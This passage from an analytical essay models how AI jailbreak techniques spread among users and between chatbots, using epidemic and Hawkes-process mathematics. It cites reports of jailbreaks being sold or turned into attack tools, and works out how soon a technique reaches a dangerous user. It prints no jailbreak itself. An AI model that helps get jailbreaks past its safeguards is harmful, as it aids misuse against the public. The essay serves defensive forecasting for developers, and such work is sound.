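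Effective distance also considers only the shortest route, so it wrongly assigns different distances to the two destinations in the network with 80 intermediate places. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) addresses this with a distance based on a random walk, which accounts for every route and includes the shortest-route version as a special case. For jailbreaks, restoring −ln γ is probably more urgent, and a rough estimate of γ is enough because γ appears inside a logarithm.

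## When it reaches most users, and which users matter

One person can bring a technique to a new chatbot, but wide use requires thousands or millions of people. The first-passage time to a chosen number of carriers, M, is fairly easy to calculate. Choosing M is harder, because the developer has to decide whose use of the technique matters.

### The time to reach M carriers

Suppose that carriers never stop sharing. When there are k of them, the next recruit appears after 1/(αk) days on average. To grow from one carrier to M, the technique has to pass through every number in between, so the waits add up:

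mean time to M carriers = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1))/α.

For large M, the sum in brackets is close to ln M + 0.577. The waits are independent, so their variances add up as well, to (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(M − 1)²)/α². However large M is, that sum stays below π²/6, and the standard deviation therefore levels off at about 1.28/α. With daily doubling, the figures are:

| Carriers | Mean time from discovery | Standard deviation |
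|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 days | 1.4 days |
| 10 | 4.1 days | 1.8 days |
| 100 | 7.5 days | 1.8 days |
| 10,000 | 14.1 days | 1.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 days | 1.9 days |

The wait for the first recruit accounts for 61 percent of the variance in the time to a million carriers, and all the waits up to the tenth carrier account for 94 percent. After that, so many people are sharing that their individual delays average out. Growing from a hundred carriers to a million takes 13.3 days, give or take three and a half hours.

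*Interacting particle systems as stochastic social dynamics* (Aldous, 2013) gives the full distribution of arrival times. The number of carriers on day t is geometric with mean e^(αt), so the chance that at least M people carry the technique by then is (1 − e^(−αt))^(M − 1), or roughly e^(−M·e^(−αt)) when M is large. The arrival time therefore follows a Gumbel distribution with a long tail of late arrivals. One technique in twenty has a million carriers within 18.3 days, and one in twenty takes more than 24.2 days.

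*Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (Morris, Maclean and Black, 2023) treats early luck as a single random shift in time, which moves the growth curve earlier or later without changing its shape. A technique that is three days late in reaching a hundred carriers will still be about three days late in reaching a million. By the time a developer can count the first hundred carriers, most of the random variation has already happened, and the main remaining error is in the growth rate. If the number of carriers doubles every 1.1 days instead of every day, growth from a hundred to a million takes 14.6 days instead of 13.3, a difference about nine times the random scatter in that stage.

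A hundred carriers may be too few to make later growth predictable if some carriers recruit far more than others. In the generation model with a mean of two recruits, the relative variance of the technique's later size, starting from n carriers, is 3/n when the number of recruits is geometric and 21/n when k = 0.1. The second case therefore needs seven times as many carriers for later growth to be equally predictable.

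### When carriers drop out

With loss, the number of carriers can fall as well as rise, and the sum above no longer applies. There is a good approximation for large M, though. Morris and colleagues give the known result that a surviving technique has about W·e^(rt) carriers, where W is exponential with mean α/r. It follows that

mean time to M carriers, given survival ≈ (ln(Mr/α) + 0.577)/r,

with a standard deviation of 1.28/r. If half of all techniques die out and the expected number of carriers doubles daily, the survivors reach a million after 19.8 days, a day sooner than without loss.

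Curran-Sebastian, Pellis and colleagues (2023), in *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions*, knew of no exact formula for this case and developed two approximations. One, due to the mathematician William Feller, replaces the whole number of cases with a continuous quantity Z:

dZ = rZ dt + √((α + β)Z) dB,

where dB is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. The noise grows only as the square root of Z, so it matters less and less as Z rises. The distribution of Z at any time is known, and the chance that Z exceeds M by day t approximates the chance that the outbreak has reached M. The other approximation works with the square root of Z, whose noise has a constant size. Dropping a term that is small except near extinction leaves a Gaussian process, which has a normal distribution at every moment.

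They checked both against 100,000 simulated outbreaks with R = 2 and an infectious period of seven days. Feller's version was more accurate at almost every threshold. The Gaussian version's tail was too long, so its 95 percent window for the epidemic's peak was 48 days wide, compared with 34 days for Feller's and 35 days for the exponential approximation above. There is therefore little reason to use the Gaussian version for a jailbreak with constant rates. Its advantage is that it extends to rates that change over time, as a jailbreak's probably do. *Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains* (2024) extends first-passage calculations to outbreaks in which new cases keep coming in from outside.

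Curran-Sebastian and colleagues also needed a rule for when to switch from the random model to a deterministic one. They switch once both of these quantities have almost stopped changing: the probability that the outbreak has died out, and the standard deviation of the number of cases divided by its mean. In their example this happens on day 34, when the expected number of cases is 125. That is about seven doubling times, so a technique with the same R that doubled daily would reach the switch after about a week.

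The threshold can also be too high, so that the outbreak has already infected a noticeable share of the population by the time it reaches it. In a city of ten million, 125 cases are a negligible share, but a small forum may have no suitable threshold. In simulations by Morris and colleagues, the time-shift method was clearly inaccurate in a population of 1,000 and slightly inaccurate in one of 10,000.

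### Running out of people

A branching process can't describe how a technique reaches most users, because it doesn't limit the number of carriers. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If the number of carriers doubles daily, it passes that figure on day 31 and reaches twice that figure on day 32.

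If k people out of n already know the technique and anyone is equally likely to tell anyone else, new carriers appear at a rate of αk(n − k)/(n − 1), not the αk that the branching process assumes. The two rates are nearly equal at first, but by the time half the population knows, the true rate is about half the branching process's rate.

Once many people know the technique, the fraction F who know it follows the logistic equation dF/dt = αF(1 − F), whose solution is

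F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(t − H))).

Here H is the day on which half the population knows. Aldous shows how to join this curve to the random early stage, and finds that H is approximately ln n/α plus a random delay with a Gumbel distribution. The mean of H is therefore

(ln n + 0.577)/α.

The time to reach half the population is also the branching process's mean time to reach all of it, so the shortage of unreached people delays the halfway point by one doubling time. In general, the technique reaches a fraction F of the population −ln(1 − F)/α later than the branching process predicts. With daily doubling, that delay is under four hours at 10 percent, one day at 50 percent and 3.3 days at 90 percent.

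In a population of 1.2 billion users, half know the technique after 31.0 days on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 days. Its reach grows from 10 percent to 90 percent of users in about six days. The last few users hear of it much later, and it takes about 62 days to reach everyone.

All this assumes that carriers never stop sharing. If they lose interest, the technique may never reach half the population. In the standard deterministic epidemic model, the fraction z who ever learn it solves z = 1 − e^(−Rz). With R = 2, z is about 80 percent. If R is below 1.39, z is less than half, so there is no time at which most users know the technique, even if it takes off.

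People also differ in how readily they take up a technique, and the keenest learn it first. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues modelled the equivalent for a disease by letting susceptibility vary widely in a city of ten million. Infections peaked on day 106 instead of day 111, but about a million fewer people were infected at the peak. By analogy, a forecast of how many people will use a jailbreak is probably more sensitive to this variation than a forecast of when its use will peak.

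### Who counts as a user

Most of the 1.2 billion will never try a jailbreak. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. The survey dates from 2024 and defines jailbreaking broadly enough that rewording a refused question would count. Under a stricter definition, the share might be one user in a thousand.

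The choice makes surprisingly little difference to the date. These are the mean times until half of each population knows, with daily doubling, no loss and all sharing inside the population:

| Population | Size | Half know after |
|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak forum in 2023 | 13,500 | 14.6 days |
| One in a thousand weekly ChatGPT users | 1.2 million | 21.0 days |
| A quarter of weekly ChatGPT users | 300 million | 29.0 days |
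| All weekly ChatGPT users | 1.2 billion | 31.0 days |

Cutting the population to a quarter brings the halfway date forward by two doubling times, and cutting it to a thousandth brings it forward by about ten. The halfway date is still a poor guide to danger, because nearly everyone in these populations is harmless. For a technique that gives real help with a serious attack, the important date is when it reaches the first person able and willing to carry one out.

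### The first dangerous user

Let h be the daily rate at which one carrier passes the technique to such a person. This is mathematically the same as taking it to another platform, so h replaces c in the two-platform formula and the mean time is ln(1 + α/h)/α. If a fraction f of the people who learn the technique are dangerous, h is αf, and for small f the mean is approximately

ln(1/f)/α.

Suppose f is one in a million, an invented figure. With daily doubling, the technique reaches the first dangerous person after 19.9 days on average, when fewer than one weekly ChatGPT user in a thousand knows it. It has a one in twenty chance of reaching that person within 15.7 days, when the expected number of carriers is about 53,000.

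The gap between this event and wide use has a simple form. If there are D dangerous people in the population, scattered at random, it follows from Aldous's result that the technique reaches the first of them before it reaches half the population by an average of

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(D − 1))/α.

As in the earlier calculation, the gap equals the time the technique takes to grow from one carrier to D carriers. For a given D, it doesn't depend on the size of the population. With daily doubling, the gap is 4.1 days if there are ten dangerous people, 7.5 days if there are a hundred and 11.1 days if there are 1,200, the number implied by a rate of one in a million. If the number of carriers doubles weekly instead, the gap for 1,200 people is 77 days. A developer who waits for signs of wide use before treating a dangerous technique as urgent will usually be too late.

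Counting carriers helps less in predicting when the technique reaches its first dangerous user than in predicting wide use. If a developer finds the technique when it has exactly 50 carriers, and the rates hold, the date of the millionth carrier is predictable to within about five hours. But the standard deviation for the first dangerous user only falls from 2.6 days to 1.9, by a formula that Jamieson-Lane and Blasius derive for outbreaks that start with several cases. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance in who tells whom, which counting carriers can't remove.

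The weakest assumption is that dangerous people are randomly distributed among those who learn the technique. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, simulates novices, who tend to pick jailbreaks with many votes on a sharing site, and experienced users, who tend to pick those gaining votes fastest. If real users behave like this, skilled attackers learn of a technique earlier than the random model predicts, and unskilled ones learn of it later.

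Some safety arguments focus on unskilled users. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a "novice actor" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Such an attacker would still need help after learning the jailbreak, so a fix that comes a few days later may still cut off most of that help. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes patching jailbreaks quickly after seeing a few examples, but acknowledges that this may be inadequate when a single output can directly cause substantial harm.

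For other harms, the first dangerous user isn't especially important. If a technique helps with petty fraud, each new fraudster adds a little to the damage, so the developer should care about how many fraudsters have it. Early on, that number is f times the number of carriers, so both double at the same rate.

### A trivial bypass and a dangerous secret

A trick that makes a chatbot swear could spread quickly because it is funny and easy to copy. If the number of people who know it doubles every day, then after 29 days it has reached 150 million people, half of the 300 million who might try such a thing. The developer may find the trick embarrassing, but it gives nobody any help with an attack, so h is zero and the wait for a first dangerous user is infinite.

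In practice, too, jailbreak attempts are a poor measure of harm. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that newer models gave significantly fewer toxic replies even though users kept trying at the same rate. The jailbreaks in its data were not much more complex than ordinary conversations. The data show what ordinary users try, so they could easily miss a technique that its owners keep to themselves.

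Suppose twenty members of a private chat group know a technique that gives real help with a serious attack. They have agreed to keep it secret, so α is zero and there is no growth to detect. But each has a 0.5 percent chance per day of selling it to somebody able and willing to use it, so the group as a whole makes such sales at a rate of 0.1 per day. The mean wait for the first sale is ten days, and there is an even chance of one within a week. After that sale, 21 people know the technique, and it may never be widely used.

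If the developer ranks the two cases by number of users, their order reverses. The secret technique is also harder to find, because twenty careful people leave far less trace than millions of careless ones. Clymer and colleagues include one safeguard suited to the secret technique, in which their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. Even that fails if one of the twenty is already willing to carry out the attack, because there is then no wait before the technique reaches an attacker.

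## How online sharing differs from epidemic contact

In the branching process, carriers recruit people one at a time, at a constant rate and independently of one another, until they lose interest. Online sharing differs in every one of these respects. Some differences require only a different rate or an extra term in the equation for the survival function. Others make one carrier's success depend on what other people do, and the equation then fails because its S² term multiplies the probabilities for two lines, which is valid only if the lines are independent.

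### One post, many carriers

A forum post can reach thousands of readers in an afternoon, so a technique may start with many carriers instead of one. If it starts with p carriers, it stays off the other platform until time t only if none of their chains of sharing has reached that platform by then. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius therefore give the probability that it hasn't arrived as S(t)^p, where S(t) is the same probability for a single carrier.

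In the earlier example, the number of carriers doubles daily and each crosses at a rate of 0.001 per day. Starting from one carrier, half the arrivals come within 9.4 days. If a post creates 1,000 carriers at once, half come within about 14 hours. The fastest 5% come within just over an hour, and the slowest 5% take more than 39 hours.

After such a post, growth matters much less. The 1,000 carriers cross at a combined rate of one per day from the start, so the median would be only 17 hours even if nobody shared the technique again. If the number of carriers doubled every six hours, the median would be about nine hours. If crossing were instead ten times rarer, it would be two and a half days. The earlier advice to measure the growth rate first therefore applies to a technique that starts small, and after a big post it is more useful to measure the crossing rate.

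Carriers may also go on posting to large audiences. To derive the effect, suppose that each carrier posts at rate a, that every post recruits m people, and that nobody loses interest. After a post, m + 1 lines must fail instead of two, so the term α(S² − S) becomes a(S^(m+1) − S). The equation still has an exact solution:

S(t) = [(a + c·e^(m(a + c)t))/(a + c)]^(−1/m).

In every row below, the expected number of carriers doubles daily and c is 0.001. Only the size of the posts differs.

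| People recruited by each post | Average time between a carrier's posts | Median arrival, from discovery | Median arrival, from the first post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 days | 9.4 days | 8.2 days |
| 10 | 14 days | 15.9 days | 5.9 days |
| 100 | 144 days | 90 days | 2.7 days |

When posts are large and rare, most of the time between discovery and arrival passes before the first post. A developer who learns of the technique from that post therefore has 2.7 days of warning in the last row, compared with 8.2 in the first. Bursts change the forecast a great deal, but the spread is still a branching process.

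### Broadcast or passed along

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) measures how common such bursts are, using about 1.2 billion tweets that linked to popular news, video, image and petition sites between July 2011 and June 2012. For each tweet, the researchers looked for an earlier one with the same link from an account the poster followed. If there were several, they chose the one the poster credited, or else the most recent. They estimate that this finds the right source about 95 percent of the time. Connecting the tweets this way produces a tree for each time somebody introduced a link, showing who got it from whom.

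A tree's structural virality is the average number of steps between all pairs of people in it. If 100 people repost a link directly from one account, almost every pair is two steps apart and the average is 1.98. If the same 100 people form a single chain, each reposting from the one before, the average is 34.

The average tree contained 1.3 tweets. About 99 percent of tweets came from the person who introduced the link or from that person's direct followers, and only one tree in 4,000 reached 100 tweets. Goel and colleagues found that these large trees ranged from near-pure broadcasts to long branching structures, but broadcasts dominated. Even for images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis*, a 2020 review of the field, also attributes the largest cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo mainly to broadcasting.

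Petitions were the exception, with a median between 7 and 8, roughly that of a tree with three or four generations. Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions lacked large accounts to broadcast them. Jailbreaks may be similar, since few celebrities post them, although a big forum could broadcast them too.

Whether a spread is broadcast or viral can't be identified from a count of posts over time. In one sample of trees with 100 to 1,000 adopters, the growth curve of the purest broadcast had almost the same shape as that of the most viral tree. This is a problem for a developer who fits an exponential to the first few days of sharing. If the carriers all came from one post, the fitted growth rate describes how quickly an audience reads its feed, and growth will stop when the audience has read the post.

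Suppose a post creates carriers who never recruit anyone. Each loses interest at a rate of 0.25 per day and takes the technique to the other platform at a rate of 0.001 per day, so each has a 0.4 percent chance of taking it there before losing interest. The chance that the technique ever arrives is 33 percent with 100 such carriers and 98 percent with 1,000. If it does arrive, it usually does so within about a week, because most carriers have lost interest by then.

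Goel and colleagues also tried to reproduce their data with a disease-like model on a simulated network of 25 million people, running it about a billion times for each setting. In the best fit, each person passed a link to about 0.5 others on average, and a few accounts had enormous followings. The model matched how often links became popular and their average structural virality, but not the variety of structures. The links all died out, as ordinary branching theory predicts for R = 0.5, but a few reached a huge account first. A low average R, measured on ordinary users, is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak will not spread widely.

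### Posts that outlast their authors

The loss rate β is based on recovery in epidemics. A recovered patient no longer infects anyone, but a forum user who loses interest leaves a post that others can find through a search engine months later. People on the platform of concern may search for it themselves.

In *Do Cascades Recur?* (2016), Cheng, Adamic and colleagues followed popular images and videos on Facebook through 2014, grouping near-identical copies together. The images alone had more than five billion reshares. In 59 percent of the image groups and 33 percent of the video groups, sharing peaked, fell by at least half and peaked again. For images, the first two bursts were 32 days apart on average, often with almost no sharing in between. New copies helped images recur, since single copies did so only 18 percent of the time. Moderately popular images recurred most, apparently because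 the most popular ones had already reached nearly everyone interested.

Cheng and colleagues used an image's first burst of sharing to predict whether it would return, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.58 when predicting the timing. Jailbreaks differ from shared images, and a fix may make an old post useless, but the finding suggests that a quiet month doesn't necessarily mean a technique is finished.

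The branching process can include old posts as a second type of carrier. Let D(t) be the probability of no arrival by time t when all that remains is one abandoned post, and let ε be the daily rate at which such a post turns a reader into a new carrier. When a carrier loses interest, the chance of no arrival becomes D instead of 1, so

dS/dt = α(S² − S) + β(D − S) − cS,

dD/dt = −εD(1 − S).

In the earlier case, half of all techniques die out (α = 1.39, β = 0.69, c = 0.001). If each abandoned post still produces one new carrier every hundred days, about half of all techniques have yet to arrive after two weeks, much as before. But that share falls to a quarter after about twelve weeks and to a tenth after about six months. As long as ε is above zero and the rates last, every technique arrives eventually. Early forecasts therefore barely change, but techniques previously counted as extinct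 are only dormant. A moderator who deletes one copy removes only that copy's contribution to the spread.

### Self-exciting models

Researchers who study social media often handle fading interest with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. If shares have happened at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the rate of new shares at time t is

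λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the background rate of shares not caused by an earlier share, and φ describes how the influence of one share changes as it ages. A common choice is φ(t) = αe^(−βt), which starts at α and decays at rate β. The area under this curve, α/β, is the expected number of further shares that one share causes directly (*Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology*, 2026), so it equals R.

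*SIR-Hawkes* (Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) compares the Hawkes process with the standard epidemic model of susceptible, infected and recovered people. In the epidemic model, a person infects others at a constant rate and then abruptly recovers at a random time. The rate of new infections, averaged over those recovery times, which nobody observes online, equals the event rate of a Hawkes process with the exponential φ, adjusted for a finite population. So a developer can estimate α and β by fitting this kind of Hawkes process to a log of shares.

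The two models still give different probabilities of early extinction. In a Hawkes process, every share has the same fading influence, so the number of further shares it causes follows a Poisson distribution. In the epidemic model, random recovery produces a geometric distribution. For R = 2, the extinction probability is 0.20 in the Hawkes process and 0.50 in the epidemic model.

A Hawkes process is most useful when φ isn't exponential. If each share causes two more on average (R = 2) and its influence fades at 0.69 per day, the number of new shares per day doubles daily. If half of that influence instead fades at 0.01 per day, as it might for a post that people keep finding by search, R is still 2, but the growth rate falls to √(0.69 × 0.01), or 0.083 per day, and doubling takes 8.3 days. A forecast based on R alone could therefore be wrong by weeks.

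Activity can linger even when R is below 1. *HawkesRank* (2026) shows that if the direct influence of one event lasts for a time τ, the chain reaction it starts lasts for about τ/(1 − R). If the direct influence lasts two days, the chain reaction lasts about four days when R is 0.5 and 20 days when R is 0.9. The closer R is to 1, the longer a developer must watch before concluding that a technique has stopped spreading.

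Rizoiu and colleagues also calculated the distribution of final sizes for retweet cascades and found two peaks, one near zero and a smaller one at a large size. At the start, nobody can tell which peak a cascade will end up near, but the odds become clearer as shares accumulate. The two peaks, found in data from a real social network, correspond to the split between techniques that die out and techniques that take off.

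The standard Hawkes process is flexible, but it adds up the influence of separate shares. Two shares raise the rate of new shares exactly twice as much as one, so the chains of shares they start remain independent until the supply of people not yet reached begins to run out.

### When one source is not enough

Unlike catching a disease, trying a technique is a choice, and one recommendation may not persuade someone to try it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion simple if contact with one source can be enough to spread it and complex if it takes two or more sources. They emphasize that multiple sources are different from multiple exposures. If each contact with a carrier transmits a disease with probability P, then E contacts transmit it with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E, even if they are all with the same carrier. In a complex contagion,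 a second contact with the same carrier doesn't make transmission more likely.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for a second source. The benefits may grow with the number of participants, the claim may lack credibility, the behaviour may lack legitimacy, or excitement may build in a group. Credibility matters most here. Doctors, for instance, were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them.

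This changes which connections matter. A long tie, a link between people who have no acquaintances in common, carries news quickly to a new part of a network. But if the person at the far end needs to hear from two people, a single long tie isn't enough. Complex contagions need wide bridges, Centola and Macy's term for several links joining the same two groups.

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this. He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies", whom they could not contact directly. When someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. In six trials, he ran the same process on two networks of equal size. In one, a person's buddies tended to share buddies with each other. In the other, he rewired the links at random,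 keeping the number of buddies per person the same.

The behaviour reached 53.77 percent of people in the clustered networks and 38.26 percent in the random ones, and spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register, and a third added a smaller increase. Fewer than 15 percent of people who joined after one invitation came back to the forum, compared with more than 30 percent after two and 40 percent after three. Registering was easy, but Centola expects reinforcement to matter more for behaviour that is difficult or requires sacrifice.

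Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, argue that the conclusion about long ties depends on an unrealistically strict threshold. They consider people arranged in a ring, most of whom adopt only after two neighbours have. If nobody adopts after one, replacing short ties with random long ones can stop the spread. If a few people do, the contagion spreads slowly along the ring until the group of adopters is large enough for two of its long ties to reach the same distant person. That person can then adopt and start the spread in a new part of the ring. For a million people, long ties speed up the spread once the chance of adopting after one contact is well above about one in a thousand. They add that empirical studies, including those that support complex contagion, find a substantial chance of adoption after a single contact.

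Suppose a technique doubles daily on one forum, and each carrier mentions it to a random member of a second forum, which has 10,000 members, at a rate of 0.001 per day. The first mention comes after 9.4 days on average. If members adopt the technique only after hearing about it from two different people, the first adoption comes after about 17 days, because it takes roughly a hundred mentions before two reach the same member. If all the mentions go to one close-knit group of 100 members, the first adoption comes after about 14 days.

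Suppose that a fraction q of members would try the technique after a single mention by a stranger. On average, the first of them adopts it ln(1/q)/α after the first mention. This delay is 3.3 days if q is one in ten and 6.6 days if it is one in a hundred. In the forum of 10,000, adoption after a single mention comes earlier on average unless q is below about one in 190. When q is above that level, a developer can account for people's reluctance by multiplying the crossing rate by q.

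Strict thresholds are a bigger problem for the model on the forum where the technique starts. If everyone there needs two sources, a lone discoverer recruits nobody, but two carriers together can recruit people neither could alone, so squaring S makes no sense. A close community with several early adopters could then adopt a technique much faster than the same number of scattered strangers, whose mentions rarely reach the same person.

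Evidence from other online content is mixed on whether jailbreaks would spread as a simple or a complex contagion. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with automated Twitter accounts, in which a complex contagion model described the spread better than a simple one. *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media* (2021) analyzed almost a billion events from platforms including Telegram, Twitter and Weibo. It found that talk about music, films and television tended to spread as a simple contagion, and controversial political discussion as a complex one. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of a decade of research, points out that a share button makes it easy for information to spread on a single exposure.

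A prompt that anybody can paste into a chatbot probably spreads much like a simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough, because the reader finds out within a minute whether the chatbot answers. It is harder to check whether an answer to a difficult technical question is correct, and a person who fears losing an account or being arrested may want proof before trying. Techniques for serious misuse could therefore need more reinforcement to spread than techniques for trivial misuse.

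Forums can supply that reinforcement in one place. When a Russian-speaking hacker posted a jailbreak tutorial in March 2026, another user confirmed in a detailed reply that the methods worked, according to *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026). Later readers of the thread heard from two sources in one visit.

Recommendation systems and visible popularity counts can raise adoption across a whole platform at once. *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement* (2025) includes this feedback in a contagion model. The sharing rate then depends on the total number of carriers, so the independence assumption fails again, though perhaps too late to affect the first arrival. With daily doubling and c = 0.001, about 93 percent of first arrivals come before the expected number of carriers reaches 10,000. If a technique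 starts trending only at that size, the forecast for first arrival is still nearly right, even though the forecast for wide use is badly wrong.

### Keeping, selling and disclosing

Unlike a virus, a jailbreak spreads through the choices of an owner who cares whether it gets fixed, and publishing it helps the developer fix it. The owner may keep it quiet, sell it, give it away or report it, and each choice implies different rates.

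The hacker in Mascellino's account, who uses the name Trim, made two of these choices in turn. He posted the tutorial on March 31, 2026. On June 21, 82 days later, he advertised a commercial tool on the same forum for finding security holes in websites, built on jailbroken Claude models, and offered free access to the first 50 testers. Customers of such a service can use a technique without learning it, so there may be one carrier and 50 users, and the number of carriers no longer measures misuse. If all 50 places were taken and each tester had a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of intending a serious attack, the chance that at least one did would be 92 percent on the day the service opened.

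Some people sell jailbreaks while others give them away. A June 2026 *Flash Report* from the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox describes a Telegram user who claimed on June 8 to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, in a channel where such jailbreaks were on offer. On June 10, one day after the release of Claude Fable 5, someone on another forum posted what he said was a complete jailbreak for it, with a demonstration and explanatory material. These are the hackers' own claims, and ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for a Fable 5 jailbreak. But they show that a seller can't count on being the only source. If someone else gives away a similar technique, the seller can no longer charge for his own and has less reason to withhold it.

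A person who reports a technique privately and tells nobody else has a sharing rate and a crossing rate of zero, and the developer may get notice at once. Barton-Cooper tried this by emailing SpaceXAI. If the developer responds with an automated message and no fix, the finder may reconsider keeping the technique private, so both rates depend on how developers treat the people who report to them.

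The earlier method for changing rates doesn't help here, because detection and repair can raise or lower these rates. A developer known for quick fixes gives owners a reason to keep a technique secret, which delays both its arrival elsewhere and notice of it. That reason disappears after the fix, when an owner loses little by publishing a technique that no longer works on one company's chatbot but may still work on another's.

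Suppose 20 people hold a technique privately and each would take it to a second chatbot at a rate of 0.001 per day. If they recruit nobody, the technique takes an average of 50 days to reach the second chatbot. Now suppose the first chatbot's developer fixes the flaw, and each of the 20 has a 10 percent chance of responding by posting the technique where users of the second chatbot will see it. The chance that at least one of them posts it is 88 percent. The second developer could not have predicted this from a crossing rate measured before the fix, and may have no warning unless the first developer passes the news on.

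## Arrivals that need no sharing

A jailbreak can reach a second chatbot without being shared, because that chatbot's users can find it themselves. In the earlier example, the twenty people who kept a jailbreak secret took 50 days on average to carry it to a second chatbot. If that chatbot's users also find it independently at a rate of 0.1 per day, the average wait falls to 8.3 days, and the first arrival is an independent discovery five times out of six. A forecast that uses only data on sharing therefore overstates how much warning developers get.

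Let ν (the Greek letter nu) be the daily rate at which people on the platform of concern find the technique for themselves. The chance that nobody does so during a short time dt is 1 − ν dt, and over t days these chances multiply to e^(−νt). If the searchers have no contact with carriers, the technique stays away only if both sharing and searching fail to bring it, so the survival function becomes

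S(t)·e^(−νt).

When the number of carriers doubles daily and c is 0.001, sharing alone brings the technique after 9.4 days on average. With ν = 0.1, the chance that nobody has found it independently by then is e^(−0.94), or about 39 percent. The chance that it has not arrived by either route is about 20 percent. These are the results for several invented values of ν:

| Independent finds per day (ν) | Mean arrival | One arrival in twenty comes within | First arrivals due to independent finds |
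|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 days | 5.2 days | none |
| 0.001 | 9.4 days | 5.1 days | 1 percent |
| 0.01 | 9.0 days | 3.6 days | 9 percent |
| 0.1 | 6.0 days | 12 hours | 60 percent |

Independent discovery affects the earliest arrivals most, because sharing starts from one carrier and takes days to build up, while searchers are at work from the first day. Independent discovery also allows a technique to arrive after everyone who shared it has lost interest.

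Independent discoveries on the original forum matter much less, because the people who make them start sharing later than the first discoverer did. Even at a rate of 0.1 per day, these discoveries make the median arrival only about six hours earlier.

### Two measurements from 2017

Governments that keep software flaws secret for spying want to know how soon someone else will find them. Two research groups tried to measure this in 2017 and got different answers.

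*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined the records of a private group of vulnerability researchers, which covered more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. All the exploits were for zero-day flaws, those for which nobody has released a fix. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the group's stockpile in the median year, and 0.87 percent in the median 90-day period.

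Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. They tried three survival models and preferred the one with a constant rate, which is the assumption behind e^(−νt). A mean of 6.9 years makes ν about 0.0004 per day, so the chance of an independent find within 9.4 days is 0.4 percent. The same rate implies that 13 percent of flaws become public in their first year, more than twice the stockpile figure. The 13 percent comes from the lifetime estimate, which uses only the 127 exploits with known dates, whereas the stockpile figure is a median of yearly shares that varied widely.

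Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the public and internal records of software projects instead. They found that 12.7 percent of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, had reports from at least two separate parties. The share was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system. It was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that was only two flaws out of 57.

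These are revised figures. The first version counted some Chrome reports that Google's own testing software had generated, and others that the same person had sent twice, as Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get*. They also withdrew a claim that their rates applied to the flaws held by the US National Security Agency, because nobody outside the agency knows what those flaws are like.

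Much of the disagreement with RAND comes from the studies asking different questions. Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public finds a flaw that a skilled private group has chosen to exploit, while Herr and colleagues asked how often any two parties report the same flaw to its maker. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers hunt for different flaws with different methods, which would keep their overlap low. Herr and colleagues accept that the questions differ but still think RAND's 90-day figure is too low, and they point out that outsiders can't check its small, secret dataset. RAND's figure is probably the better guide to a jailbreak that took a specialist weeks to construct, and Herr and colleagues' figure to one that many hobbyists could find.

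Their own figure has errors in both directions. People seldom report a flaw after a fix is public, and criminals don't report flaws at all, so the records miss some rediscoveries. But some finds may not be independent, because when a well-known researcher reports a flaw in a program, others start looking at it too.

The timing of duplicate reports in the data doesn't fit a constant rate. For Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9 percent of flaws within a month and 10.2 percent within a year. A constant rate with the same yearly total would put less than 1 percent in the first month. Part of the drop after the first month must come from fixes, because people stop reporting a flaw once it's fixed. Another likely cause is that flaws differ in difficulty, so other people find the easy ones quickly and rarely find the rest.

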